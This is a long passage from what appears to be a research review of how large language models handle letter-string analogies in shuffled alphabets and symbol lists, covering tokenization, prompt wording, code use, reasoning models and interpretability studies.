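On this argument, a model does worse in a new alphabet because familiar strings can interfere, which applies mainly to shuffled letters, and because the task is rare, which applies to any new list. Rarity alone seems too broad an explanation, though. Doubling `@` must be about as rare in training text as finding the symbol after it, yet the models could double symbols without trouble when Stevenson and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so the models lacked practice with the order of the list.

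However, a model can get perfect scores on two tasks even if one is harder for it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems in writing before answering. At first o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task. The researchers then made the sorting harder by using only words that begin with i, and o1 did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. On acronyms, it scored 100% when joining the first letters of the words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second kind. Doubling a symbol might likewise be harder for a model than doubling a letter, even if its scores on five easy questions don't show it.

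o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model dates from September 2024, so these results are poor evidence about current models, but written reasoning did not remove the effect from the first model of this kind that the researchers tested.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that people are less sensitive to frequency than models are. They present their results as evidence that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them.

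### The same symbols in Unicode order

The most direct test of learned order is a small experiment in an appendix. Stevenson and colleagues noticed an unintended difference between their Greek and symbol alphabets. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number so that computers can store it. It numbers the Greek letters in alphabetical order, but the symbols were not listed in numerical order, with `*` at 42, `@` at 64, `%` at 37 and `!` at 33.

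The researchers therefore sorted the symbols by their Unicode numbers and ran the puzzles again. Sorting the twelve symbols printed in the article gives `! # $ % * : = ? @ ^ { ~`. Reference tables of characters use this order, so the models had probably met long stretches of it in training. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Latin | Greek | Symbols, original order | Symbols, Unicode order |
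|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| All four | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Claude and Gemma each gained 32 percentage points when the list was sorted, and Claude did as well as it had in Greek. Sorting should not have helped if they had failed only because they handle characters such as `@` and `{` badly, so much of their difficulty evidently lay in the order of the list. Over all four models, sorting closed 18 points of the 43-point gap between Latin letters and symbols.

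Each score rests on only 25 answers, Stevenson and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the study, because they gave each model five puzzles in five different wordings. A rough calculation from these numbers gives the following 95% ranges for the effect of sorting:

| Model | Change in percentage points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | +32 | +6 to +58 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +32 | +12 to +52 |
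| GPT-4o | 0 | −27 to +27 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | +8 | −16 to +32 |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if five wordings of one puzzle were five separate puzzles. The gains for Claude and Gemma are probably real but could be much smaller than 32 points. The experiment could also have missed gains of 20 points for GPT-4o and Llama. It is too small to show that sorting helps Claude more than GPT-4o, although Claude's gain in the table is larger.

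Stevenson and colleagues write that their main finding held in all cases, since every model still scored lower on sorted symbols than on Latin letters. But the remaining difference is 12 points for Claude, or three answers out of 25, and four answers for GPT-4o. Chance could easily produce either difference, but Llama's difference of 44 points is much too large to be due to chance.

The result also affects how to interpret the tests on symbol lists. Lewis and Mitchell's models did worse on symbols than on shuffled letters. Interference from a memorised order could still explain some of these errors, because symbols have such an order too, though a weaker one than the alphabet. `#`, `$` and `%` are consecutive in Unicode and adjacent on an American keyboard. In the original list the symbol after `#` is `~`, and a model that relied on the learned order would write `$`. Counting how many of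 the models' wrong answers follow Unicode or keyboard order would show how often this happened.

Claude's improvement has at least two explanations. It may have recognized the sorted list and used an order it had already stored, as Stevenson and colleagues suggest when they argue that models need a representation of the alphabet from training. In that case, Claude can find the next item among unusual characters, but only in an order it already knows. Or it may have read both lists from the prompt, with a stored order interfering more with the original list. In that case, Claude can find the next item in a new order, but an order it already knows often interferes. Testing Greek letter names in a shuffled order would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the familiar items but remove their familiar sequence.

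GPT-4o fits neither explanation well. It could recite the Greek alphabet in order but scored the same in Greek as on either list of symbols. In the main experiment it had also scored 22 points lower in Greek than in Latin, so knowing the order was not enough to bring it up to its Latin score.

### The misprinted list and the Unicode test

In the printed symbol list, `?` follows `{`, but in the answer key `=` does. This mismatch matters more for this test than for the main one. A 2025 version of the study has the same list and key, so the mismatch was still there when the study was published in 2026.

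If the models had received the printed list, a perfect solver would have scored only 0.40, Claude's exact score with the original order. In that case, because sorting the symbols required a new answer key, Claude's rise to 0.72 could have come from correcting the key rather than from the new order.

GPT-4o's score makes it unlikely that the models received the list as printed in the article. GPT-4o scored 0.60 with the original order, or 15 answers out of 25, whereas a model that followed the printed list on the five basic puzzles could have been credited with at most 10. To reach 15, GPT-4o would have had to repeatedly write `=` where its list had `?`. The models probably received a list that matched the key, as the people in the study must have, and the error is probably only in the article, though it remains unexplained.

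### How software splits the strings

Tokenisation cannot explain why accuracy falls in shuffled alphabets if the letters are separated by spaces. Lewis and Mitchell spaced their letters this way, so shuffling the alphabet changed the order of the tokens but left the tokens themselves nearly the same, and the models still lost accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the sorted symbols, because Claude received nearly the same tokens as before.

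Even when letters are separated by spaces, their tokens aren't entirely uniform. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), which examines how models count letters in strings, found that a separator consistently shares a token with the letter next to it. So a b c probably reaches a model as "a", " b" and " c", with a space inside the second and third tokens. Each letter has its own token, but the same letter has a different token at the start of a string than later in it. In some models, the first letter also merged with a quotation mark in front of it. Stevenson and colleagues put their alphabets in quotation marks, so this may have affected the first item of each list, in both the Latin and symbol alphabets.

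Tokenisation causes more trouble when it puts several items in one token. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, give the example of a puzzle that turns 8686 into 6868. Without spaces, some tokenisers split these strings into 86 86 and 68 68. The rule swaps single digits, but the model receives them only in pairs, and nothing in the token for 86 marks it as the reverse of the token for 68. Mirchandani and colleagues blame this kind of formatting for many models' earlier very low scores on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles.

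However, models can learn something about what their tokens contain. McCoy and colleagues gave all five of their models a spelling test and found that the models could reliably spell their tokens. A model may therefore have learned that 86 consists of an 8 and a 6 and still have much more difficulty detecting the pattern.

Tokenization could also matter because Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, and the amount of text that fits into ten tokens depends on the model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared tokenizers and found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another. The limit could matter most in Greek, where the models had to write out the letters' names.

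The answers are short, which limits how serious this can have been. The longest contain four names but only two different ones, as in "kappa kappa mu mu". This answer goes over the limit only if "kappa" and "mu" together take more than five tokens. If each space joins the word after it, "mu" takes at most two tokens, so "kappa" would need at least four. That seems unlikely for a five-letter word that is common in scientific writing. Some of the shifted versions have longer names, as in "theta theta kappa kappa", which would be cut off if each name took three tokens.

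A cut-off would also affect only the three puzzles whose answers have three or four names, not the two whose answers have two. The wrong answers would be correct up to the point where they stop. Anyone with the models' Greek answers could check for both patterns. The limit should matter even less for the symbol puzzles, because their longest answer has four characters.

### Random tokens in place of digits

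Mirchandani and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the problem of splitting. They gave models grid puzzles from ARC as rows of digits, then replaced each digit with a token drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In one example, 8 becomes "falls", 6 becomes "+#" and 9 becomes "Chev", so the row 8 6 8 6 reads "falls +# falls +#". Every item is a single token, so the pattern is preserved even though the text is meaningless.

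The model was text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 used in the early alphabet experiments. It solved 85 of 800 problems with digits. With random tokens, it solved about half as many, an average of 44 over five random alphabets.

Some of that loss may be unrelated to reasoning. ARC was public, and GPT-3 may have seen parts of it in training. If so, random tokens would also have made it harder for the model to recall answers. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generated new puzzles by combining operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating items. For example, 5 3 0 becomes 3 5 and 7 6 1 becomes 6 7, so 4 8 5 should become 8 4. GPT-3 solved 75% of these puzzles with the usual characters and 58% with random tokens.

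These rules depend on which items are the same and where they stand, so they are closer to sameness rules than to order rules. GPT-3 kept more than three quarters of its accuracy on them in material stranger than any symbol list. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet and raised the interval, the same model got fewer than one in ten right on most order rules. The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison; for instance, the generated puzzles came with several solved examples, while a letter-string puzzle has one. Even so, the results fit the rule check on newer models, which could still apply repetition rules after the alphabet changed but not order rules.

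The loss of 17 points still shows that unfamiliar tokens can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't have to look anything up in a list and no item has been split. Unfamiliar tokens could also explain part of the fall on symbols. The random tokens may have introduced associations too, since a model has learned what usually follows "falls" and has to ignore it here.

No published experiment appears to have varied tokenization alone in letter-string puzzles, though this would be easy to do with an open model. A researcher could pose the same puzzles in the same alphabets with spaces, with commas and with no separators, and could also feed in one chosen token per item directly, as Mirchandani and colleagues suggest. If the difference in performance between alphabets stayed the same throughout, that would rule out tokenization as its cause.

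### Five wordings of the same question

Stevenson and colleagues tried five wordings before choosing one for the main experiment. These are the shares of correct answers, with the three alphabets pooled:

| Wording | Claude 3.5 | Gemma-2 27B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 405B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question: what does i j k change to if a b c changes to a b d? | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
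| a b c is to a b d, as i j k is to ? | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| An arrow from each string to its changed version | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| "Let's try to complete the pattern", strings in brackets | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Strings in brackets, no instruction | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The best wording beats the worst by 22 points, as much as GPT-4o's score fell from Latin to Greek in the main experiment. Wording affected Llama and Gemma most, with each scoring about twice as high on the best wording as on the worst. Every score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 17, presumably the 15 test puzzles and two practice ones, so small differences mean little. The first two wordings differ by only three correct answers across all four models combined.

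A prompt format can create a difference in scores between alphabets only if it lowers scores more for some alphabets than for others, and square brackets probably do. Stevenson and colleagues found that the bracketed format, which Webb and colleagues had used for GPT-3, worked well for Latin and Greek but less well for symbols, and they point out that the brackets are themselves symbols. In a line such as `[* @] [* %]`, a model has to work out which characters belong to the puzzle and which only enclose it, a distinction that is obvious when the puzzle uses letters.

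Lewis and Mitchell's scores on symbols may be too low because their models had to complete a bracketed string. But brackets can't explain the decline in scores on shuffled letters, which had the same format as the ordinary alphabet. They also can't explain Stevenson and colleagues' main results with children and adults, which used the first wording, without brackets.

The test with sorted symbols used all five wordings, two of them with brackets, so the brackets could account for part of the remaining difference between Latin letters and sorted symbols. They should affect the comparison between the two symbol orders less, since both used the same wordings.

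### Earlier answers in the prompt

In the main experiment, the earlier conversation stayed in the prompt so that the models could learn during the test. Stevenson and colleagues' smaller rerun gave each puzzle on its own, and the table compares the scores with and without the conversation history:

| Model | Latin, with and without history | Greek, with and without | Symbols, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
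| Claude 3.5 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.04 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.43 |

Including the earlier conversation helped Claude in every alphabet. It helped Llama in Latin but seems to have hurt it in Greek and in symbols, where Llama's score more than doubled without it. Stevenson and colleagues call the changes for Llama and Gemma on symbols significant because the standard errors around the scores do not overlap. The usual criterion is stricter, and both changes are borderline under it.

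Without the conversation history, the difference between Latin and symbols was smaller for all four models. The average difference fell from 47 points to about 35, mostly because Llama's fell from 56 to 24. Keeping the history raised most scores, but it may also have made the models look worse at transfer.

One possible reason is that a model treats its earlier answers as examples to follow. When it reached the symbol puzzles, the prompt already contained its ten answers in the Latin and Greek alphabets, with any mistakes left uncorrected. A wrong answer to the first symbol puzzle would then make a similar mistake on the second more likely. Giving the symbol puzzles first would separate the effect of the alphabet from the effect of the earlier puzzles, and correcting the earlier answers in the prompt would show how much the models' own mistakes reduced their accuracy.

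## Counting, code and written reasoning

In 2024 Webb and colleagues replied to both groups of critics in a preprint, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in revised form in 2025. They accepted that GPT models do badly in shuffled alphabets but blamed the need to count positions in the new list. If so, a model that gets help with counting should solve the puzzles. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

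### GPT-4 with and without code

The puzzles used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet and all six transformations, with no generalizations. Webb and colleagues recruited 99 people for puzzles with an interval of one and another 97 for an interval of two. Each person attempted six puzzles, one for each transformation. GPT-4 without code received 300 puzzles at each interval. The version with code received only 60 at each, because the researchers had to score its long answers by hand.

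People did far better than GPT-4 alone, which solved 21.7% of the puzzles. Once GPT-4 could run code, the preprint reported no significant difference between its accuracy and people's (P = 0.496). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The published version gives P = 0.92 for the same comparison.

Neither figure shows that the two were equal. With 60 puzzles at each interval, the 95% margin of error around the model's accuracy is about 12 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The average also hides large differences between transformations. The preprint's error counts imply these numbers of correct answers out of ten for GPT-4 with code:

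| Transformation | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All six | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

GPT-4 with code was close to perfect on some rules but never gave the expected answer on problems that required fixing the letter that didn't belong. Counting is an unlikely cause of those errors, because GPT-4 could use a program to turn t n c r q into the positions 8, 9, 23, 11 and 12, which make the wrong letter obvious. Of its 20 answers to these problems, 16 followed a valid rule other than the one in the answer key.

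### A puzzle worked through in positions

The preprint prints one of GPT-4's answers in full. The alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t and later runs q a h v g m. In the puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program that numbers the letters from 0, so that x is 0 and y is 1:

| String | Positions |
|---|---|
| q a h v | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
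| q a h m | 12, 13, 14, 17 |
| k w b f | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Answer: k w b t | 3, 4, 5, 8 |

After seeing the first two rows of numbers, GPT-4 wrote that only the last item changes, from 15 to 17. It then wrote a second program that added two to the alphabet position of the last letter in k w b f and turned the result back into a letter.

Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in this example the code also did the addition and converted the results back into letters. Still, GPT-4 compared the strings, stated the rule and decided how to apply it to the new string, without being told to use code or that positions mattered, so it is hard to call this a failure to see the analogy. A critic can still object that GPT-4 found the rule among whole numbers, whose order it had learned in training, and so never had to apply "next" to an unfamiliar list.

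GPT-4 got nine out of ten extension problems wrong when the interval was two, which requires skipping a letter. In all nine, it assumed an interval of one without running code to measure it, and added the very next letter. In the tenth, it measured the interval with code and answered correctly. Webb and colleagues regard this as further evidence that counting limits the model. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 expected an interval of one, and so didn't check, because people and programs nearly always extend a sequence by its next item. It found the interval of two in nine of the ten successor problems.

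GPT-4 could have memorized the answers, because its training data ran to December 2023, four months after Hodel and West published their puzzles. The researchers therefore tested the version with code on a new alphabet, beginning n h v b o p, and it did about as well as before (P = 0.52). They also tested an older GPT-4 without code, whose training data ended in April 2023, and its accuracy was similar to the newer model's (P = 0.12). Memorization is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement.

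### Code or room to reason

In the preprint's comparison, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The prompt for GPT-4 without code asked for only the answer. The version with code had no such restriction, and it typically wrote out a plan, ran a program, commented on the output and continued. It might have done better because it could reason in writing, whether or not code helped it count.

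Smaller differences between the two setups could favor either one. GPT-4 alone ran at temperature 0 and the version with code at temperature 1, which makes answers more variable. The version with code sometimes refused to answer because it found the pattern too uncertain, so the researchers asked again until it answered.

In the published version, Webb and colleagues added two conditions that largely separate code from written reasoning. In one, GPT-4 could reason in writing but not use code. It did better than when it had to answer at once (P = 0.004), but still did much worse than people (P = 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) and worse than GPT-4 with code (P = 4.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>). In the other, they told GPT-4 with code not to use code, and its accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

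Code therefore accounts for most of the gain. The second result is a little puzzling, because if that model could still write out its steps, it should have improved somewhat, as GPT-4 did in the first condition.

Code also does more than count. A program finds a letter in a list without error, records what it finds, and has no memorized alphabet to interfere. GPT-4's improvement with code could therefore mean that, without it, the model counts badly, loses track of its lookups, or keeps slipping back into the ordinary alphabetical order. Printing each letter's position in the prompt and withholding code would test the counting explanation more directly.

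Webb and colleagues also cite GPT-4's low accuracy at naming the interval between two letters in a shuffled alphabet, but this evidence has the same weakness. A model that measured the interval in the ordinary alphabet would also be wrong nearly every time, however well it counted. The wrong answers would show which happened, because a miscount should usually be close to the right number, while the interval in the ordinary alphabet is often far from it.

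### Do the puzzles require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that a solver must convert letters into positions. In one of their examples, in the same alphabet, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver has to make the same kind of change to p d i c. The solver can see that n comes right after t, then find c and read the letter after it, which gives p d i s, without knowing that b is the sixth letter or p the twenty-first. Lewis and Mitchell say they created the new alphabets to test whether a solver understands "next" and "previous" in this general way.

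They also object that arithmetic does not belong in the task. Hofstadter and Mitchell had specified that letter-string puzzles should not depend on facts such as t being eleven letters after i, because the domain was meant to isolate general mechanisms of analogy. They also point out that Webb and colleagues never tested the code version on lists of symbols, where the models had done worst.

Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument about counting when the interval is one. All their problems without generalization use this interval, so they need no counting. GPT-4 also almost always named the next or previous letter correctly in their comprehension checks, so poor counting cannot explain its failures on these problems.

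The code experiment nevertheless weakens the conclusion critics draw from those failures. With an interval of one, GPT-4 solved all 20 extension and successor problems and eight of ten predecessor problems when it could run code. A model with no grasp of these relations would not have known what to program. Its earlier failures came from some difficulty between reading the list and writing the answer, which running code removed. The appeal to the spirit of Hofstadter's domain doesn't affect this, because it is about which methods should count as analogy-making, not why the model failed.

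The counting explanation is more plausible when the interval is two, because finding the neighbouring letter is no longer enough. GPT-4 on its own did much worse at this interval than at an interval of one, and so did people (P = 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>), although the students Hodel and West tested had done about as well with an interval of two as on the original puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell's reply doesn't cover this case well, since "next" and "previous" alone do not solve it.

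Still, these problems require very little counting. A solver only needs to skip one letter, and children in Stevenson and colleagues' study managed a step of two about half the time. A model that fails at this has trouble with a very simple relation in a new list, and calling the trouble "counting" makes it sound more peripheral than it is.

### Reasoning models have not taken the test

Since late 2024, AI companies have released many reasoning models, which, like o1, often write thousands of tokens before answering. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a reasoning model on letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet or a symbol list.

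Recent papers still depend on the older results. On letter strings, the May 2026 review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* cites Lewis and Mitchell's tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* includes new letter-string tests from September 2026, but on two small open models and in the ordinary alphabet.

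The missing experiment would be easy to run. Many reasoning models let the user set how long they reason, so a researcher could give one model the same puzzles at several settings, in the ordinary alphabet, in shuffled ones and in symbols, with no access to code. If the gap between alphabets closed as the model reasoned longer, too little room to reason would explain much of the gap. If the gap stayed the same, that explanation would be doubtful.

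### Symbols in place of digits, with a reasoning model

The closest published evidence is a preliminary experiment in an appendix to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on ARC (now ARC-AGI-1) and the harder ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which a solver sees a few grids change and has to change another grid in the same way. In the usual text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for colours. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, `!` for 0, `?` for 1 and so on, and ran each version twice:

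| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost about 14 percentage points on the first set, although it could reason before answering and the choice of characters should not affect the puzzles. The researchers suspect that training on many such puzzles written in digits had fitted the model to that format. It may also have treated the digits as numbers. The researchers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro do this on similar grids, where it ranked shapes by the numerical value of their colour codes.

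This is evidence that unfamiliar characters can still lower a reasoning model's accuracy. It is weaker evidence about alphabets, because the symbols had no set order and the intended rules did not need one. GPT-5.2 kept more than 80% of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much accuracy people would lose by working from grids of symbols.

### More reasoning, and more tools

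The main experiment in the same paper used the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which are simpler, and varied how long models could reason and whether they could run Python code. OpenAI's o3 solved 68.3% of the puzzles in text form at its low reasoning setting and 77.1% at medium. People solved 73%, though they saw the grids as pictures.

Code did not help with the text versions. At medium effort, o3 went from 77.1% without code to 75.6% with it, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 60.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 55.0%. With pictures, code raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. Code seems to help when it handles a step that the model does badly, which fits GPT-4's large gain in shuffled alphabets.

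The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. With pictures and code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. A model can evidently find a rule and fail to apply it, as Webb and colleagues believe GPT-4 did. In the text versions, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. Solving every symbol puzzle would therefore not be enough to show that a reasoning model was using the order of the list.

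### Longer puzzles and larger numbers

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, compared reasoning models with older ones on puzzles adapted from Raven's matrices, a common intelligence test. The solver sees rows of items described by numbers and has to choose the item that completes the last row. The researchers lengthened the rows from three items to ten and raised the number of possible values from 10 to 1,000. The table gives accuracy on the attributes that follow an arithmetic rule:

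| Model | Original puzzles | Longer rows, 1,000 values | Tokens written on the longer puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 45.0% | 0.4% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 8.4% | 21 |
| Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 69.4% | 54.4% | 6,324 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 65.8% | 5,505 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.1% | 60.1% | 19,449 |

On average, the two older models fell from 59.3% to 4.4%, while R1 and o3-mini fell from 80.5% to 63.0%. The older models also had an advantage, because the researchers split each puzzle into simpler questions for them but gave the reasoning models a single prompt.

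The most useful comparison is between the two Llama models. One is an ordinary Llama, and the other is a Llama of the same size that was distilled from R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. The ordinary model solved almost none of the harder puzzles, while the distilled one solved more than half. Someone who tested only the ordinary model could have wrongly concluded that a network of this kind and size cannot extend an arithmetic rule to longer rows and larger numbers.

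Camposampiero and colleagues made a test harder for the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 by adding ten irrelevant attributes with random values and replacing each exact value with a spread of probabilities. One change alone lowered o3-mini's overall accuracy from 81.0% to about 70%, and the other alone lowered it to about 76%. Both changes together lowered it to 17.0%, and R1's to about 23%. Guessing would give 12.5%. People did not take this test either.

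### Newly invented grammars

Using a new alphabet means following a convention that appears only in the prompt. Petty, Hu and colleagues tested this ability on a much larger scale in *RELIC* (2026). They randomly generated 200 artificial grammars, each with up to several hundred rules, over meaningless symbols such as t43 and t51. The model read a grammar and a string and had to decide whether the grammar could produce the string. For example, one small grammar produces t43 t51 t66 t72 but not the same string with the first two symbols swapped.

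In tests from April and May 2025, o3 scored highest of eight models at 70.4%, ahead of GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4% and o4-mini, another reasoning model, at 59.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to near chance on the largest grammars.

The number of steps can explain that decline, but unfamiliarity can't, because the symbols are equally meaningless in small and large grammars. Petty and colleagues found that the models wrote more as strings got longer, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though longer strings take more work to solve correctly. At the same point, three models whose reasoning the researchers could read stopped deriving strings from the rules and began to guess. The researchers infer that o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning was hidden, did the same.

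A symbol-list puzzle needs a few lookups, so it is at the easy end of this scale. The grammar results therefore give some reason to expect that reasoning models would handle short puzzles in new alphabets but make errors if the lists and strings became very long.

### Older scores and current models

Most of the alphabet experiments tested models released between 2022 and 2024 and required them to answer immediately. There is a theoretical reason not to treat those scores as a limit on later models. Petty and colleagues explain that a model that answers immediately can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the problem is. Writing intermediate steps lets it do more, because each new token can build on the ones before it. A short letter-string puzzle may well fit within the fixed number, so the theory doesn't predict failure, but the model has to find a rule, look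 up several letters and compose the answer within the same few steps.

Models have also become much more capable. By late 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures in research mathematics that had been open for decades, which takes long arguments about objects defined only for the purpose. That is hard to reconcile with a general inability to work with new conventions. It doesn't show how the same systems would do on symbol lists, since a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at a simpler one. GPT-5.2's loss on symbol grids is a reason to test this.

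Lewis and Mitchell defend simple prompts as the most appropriate way to measure the ability to solve new problems without training or examples. They agree with Webb and colleagues that this is the most interesting case, because in people this ability is closely tied to analogy. But a prompt without examples can still let a model reason before it answers. Lewis and Mitchell's human participants had no training on the puzzles either, and they could look back at the alphabet as often as they liked before typing an answer.

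## What happens inside the models and in models trained from scratch

A model that answers t n j a instead of t n j q in Hodel and West's alphabet may have missed the rule, or it may have found the rule and misread the list. The wrong answer is the same in both cases. Some companies publish their models' weights, including Meta for Llama, Google for Gemma and Alibaba for Qwen, so researchers can look inside these models and check whether the rule was present when the answer went wrong.

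A language model such as Llama-3.1 70B turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in 80 layers. Each layer has 64 attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers can record a head's output on one prompt to see what information it carries. In activation patching, they insert that output while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes, the information affects the model's behaviour.

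### Finding a relation and using it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They dropped any analogy that the model could complete without the first pair and kept only those whose facts it knew, so its errors were unlikely to come from gaps in knowledge.

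The researchers could decode the relation, here "author of", from the model's activity much more often when its answer was right than when it was wrong. They could decode information about the individual books and people in both cases. So some errors came from a missing relation.

To test whether that was the whole problem, Lee and colleagues took analogies that a model had failed and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved. This changed the model's behaviour in at most 38.4% of cases. In the remaining cases, they patched activity around the word "as", which links the two pairs, and corrected up to 38.1% of the answers. Where this worked, the model apparently had usable information about the relation but did not carry it over to the new pair. Even if both maximums came from the same model, nearly two fifths of the failures would remain unexplained.

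Lee and colleagues point out that for people, the hard part of an analogy is usually finding the relation, and applying it is fairly easy. That difference matters for the alphabet experiments, where critics take people's steady scores as a sign that the new versions add little difficulty. Lee and colleagues did not test letter strings, so their percentages don't apply to those experiments.

### Looking for a general "next"

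Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for the abstract idea that Stevenson's study with children had found wanting. They asked whether Llama-3.1, in its versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, represents "next" and "previous" in the same way wherever they occur. They called this property conceptual invariance and defined it as

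f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

Here x is a prompt that expresses a concept, f(x) is the model's internal activity, and T is a set of changes that don't alter the concept, such as translating the prompt or turning it into a multiple-choice question. The equation requires the activity to be the same after any of these changes. If a model has an invariant representation of "antonym", then "hot → cold" and its French translation produce the same activity. With an invariant representation of "next", so would "Monday → Tuesday" and "c → d".

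No real model meets this condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each attention head came. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that works as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts and record the head's output for each.
2. Calculate how similar the outputs are for every pair of prompts.
3. Draw up the table of similarities that an ideal head would produce, with a 1 for two prompts about the same concept and a 0 for any other pair.
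4. Measure how well the real similarities follow the ideal ones, using a rank correlation.

The verbal concepts were antonym, category (as in "table → furniture") and translation, each in two language versions and a multiple-choice version. For "next" and "previous", some prompts used familiar lists, such as weekdays, months, letters and numbers. Others marked a position among letters or words with a star. In `. a c . * b . d`, for example, the letter before the star is c.

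The best head for verbal concepts scored 0.75. A perfect head would score only a little over 0.8, because the ideal table contains only ones and zeros. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. When the researchers combined the three best heads into what they call a concept vector, antonym prompts produced similar patterns across languages (0.8 on average) and somewhat less similar patterns when the format changed to multiple choice (0.7). Prompts about "next" and "previous" grouped by the known list they used, or by whether they contained words or letters.

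Yet the larger model correctly answered 98% of the questions about known lists and 62% of those with a star. It could evidently use the relations without a shared representation of them, or at least without one this method can detect. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it relied on other strategies, which work on lists the model has learned but do not generalize well.

The star puzzles and the known lists may involve different concepts, since "the letter before the star" is about position in a line of text and "the day before Tuesday" is about an order the model has memorized. But the source of the answer is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The antonym prompts also varied in this way, with the model recalling the answer in some and picking it from a set of options in others, and the representation of "antonym" stayed largely the same.

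### The test on shuffled alphabets

Opiełka and colleagues then gave the 70-billion-parameter model letter-string puzzles adapted from Lewis and Mitchell's, with 20 prompts for each alphabet. It scored close to zero on "previous", so they analysed only "next":

| Alphabet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 |
| 2 letters moved | 0.10 |
| 5 letters moved | 0.05 |
| 10 letters moved | 0.00 |
| 20 letters moved | 0.00 |
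| Symbol list | 0.15 |

The researchers found that the model's activity formed a separate cluster for each task. Even the ordinary alphabet produced different patterns in a letter-string puzzle and in a plain question about the next letter. If the model had one representation of ordered lists, its activity in a slightly shuffled alphabet should have resembled its activity on known lists, and resembled it less as more letters moved, but the researchers found no such gradient.

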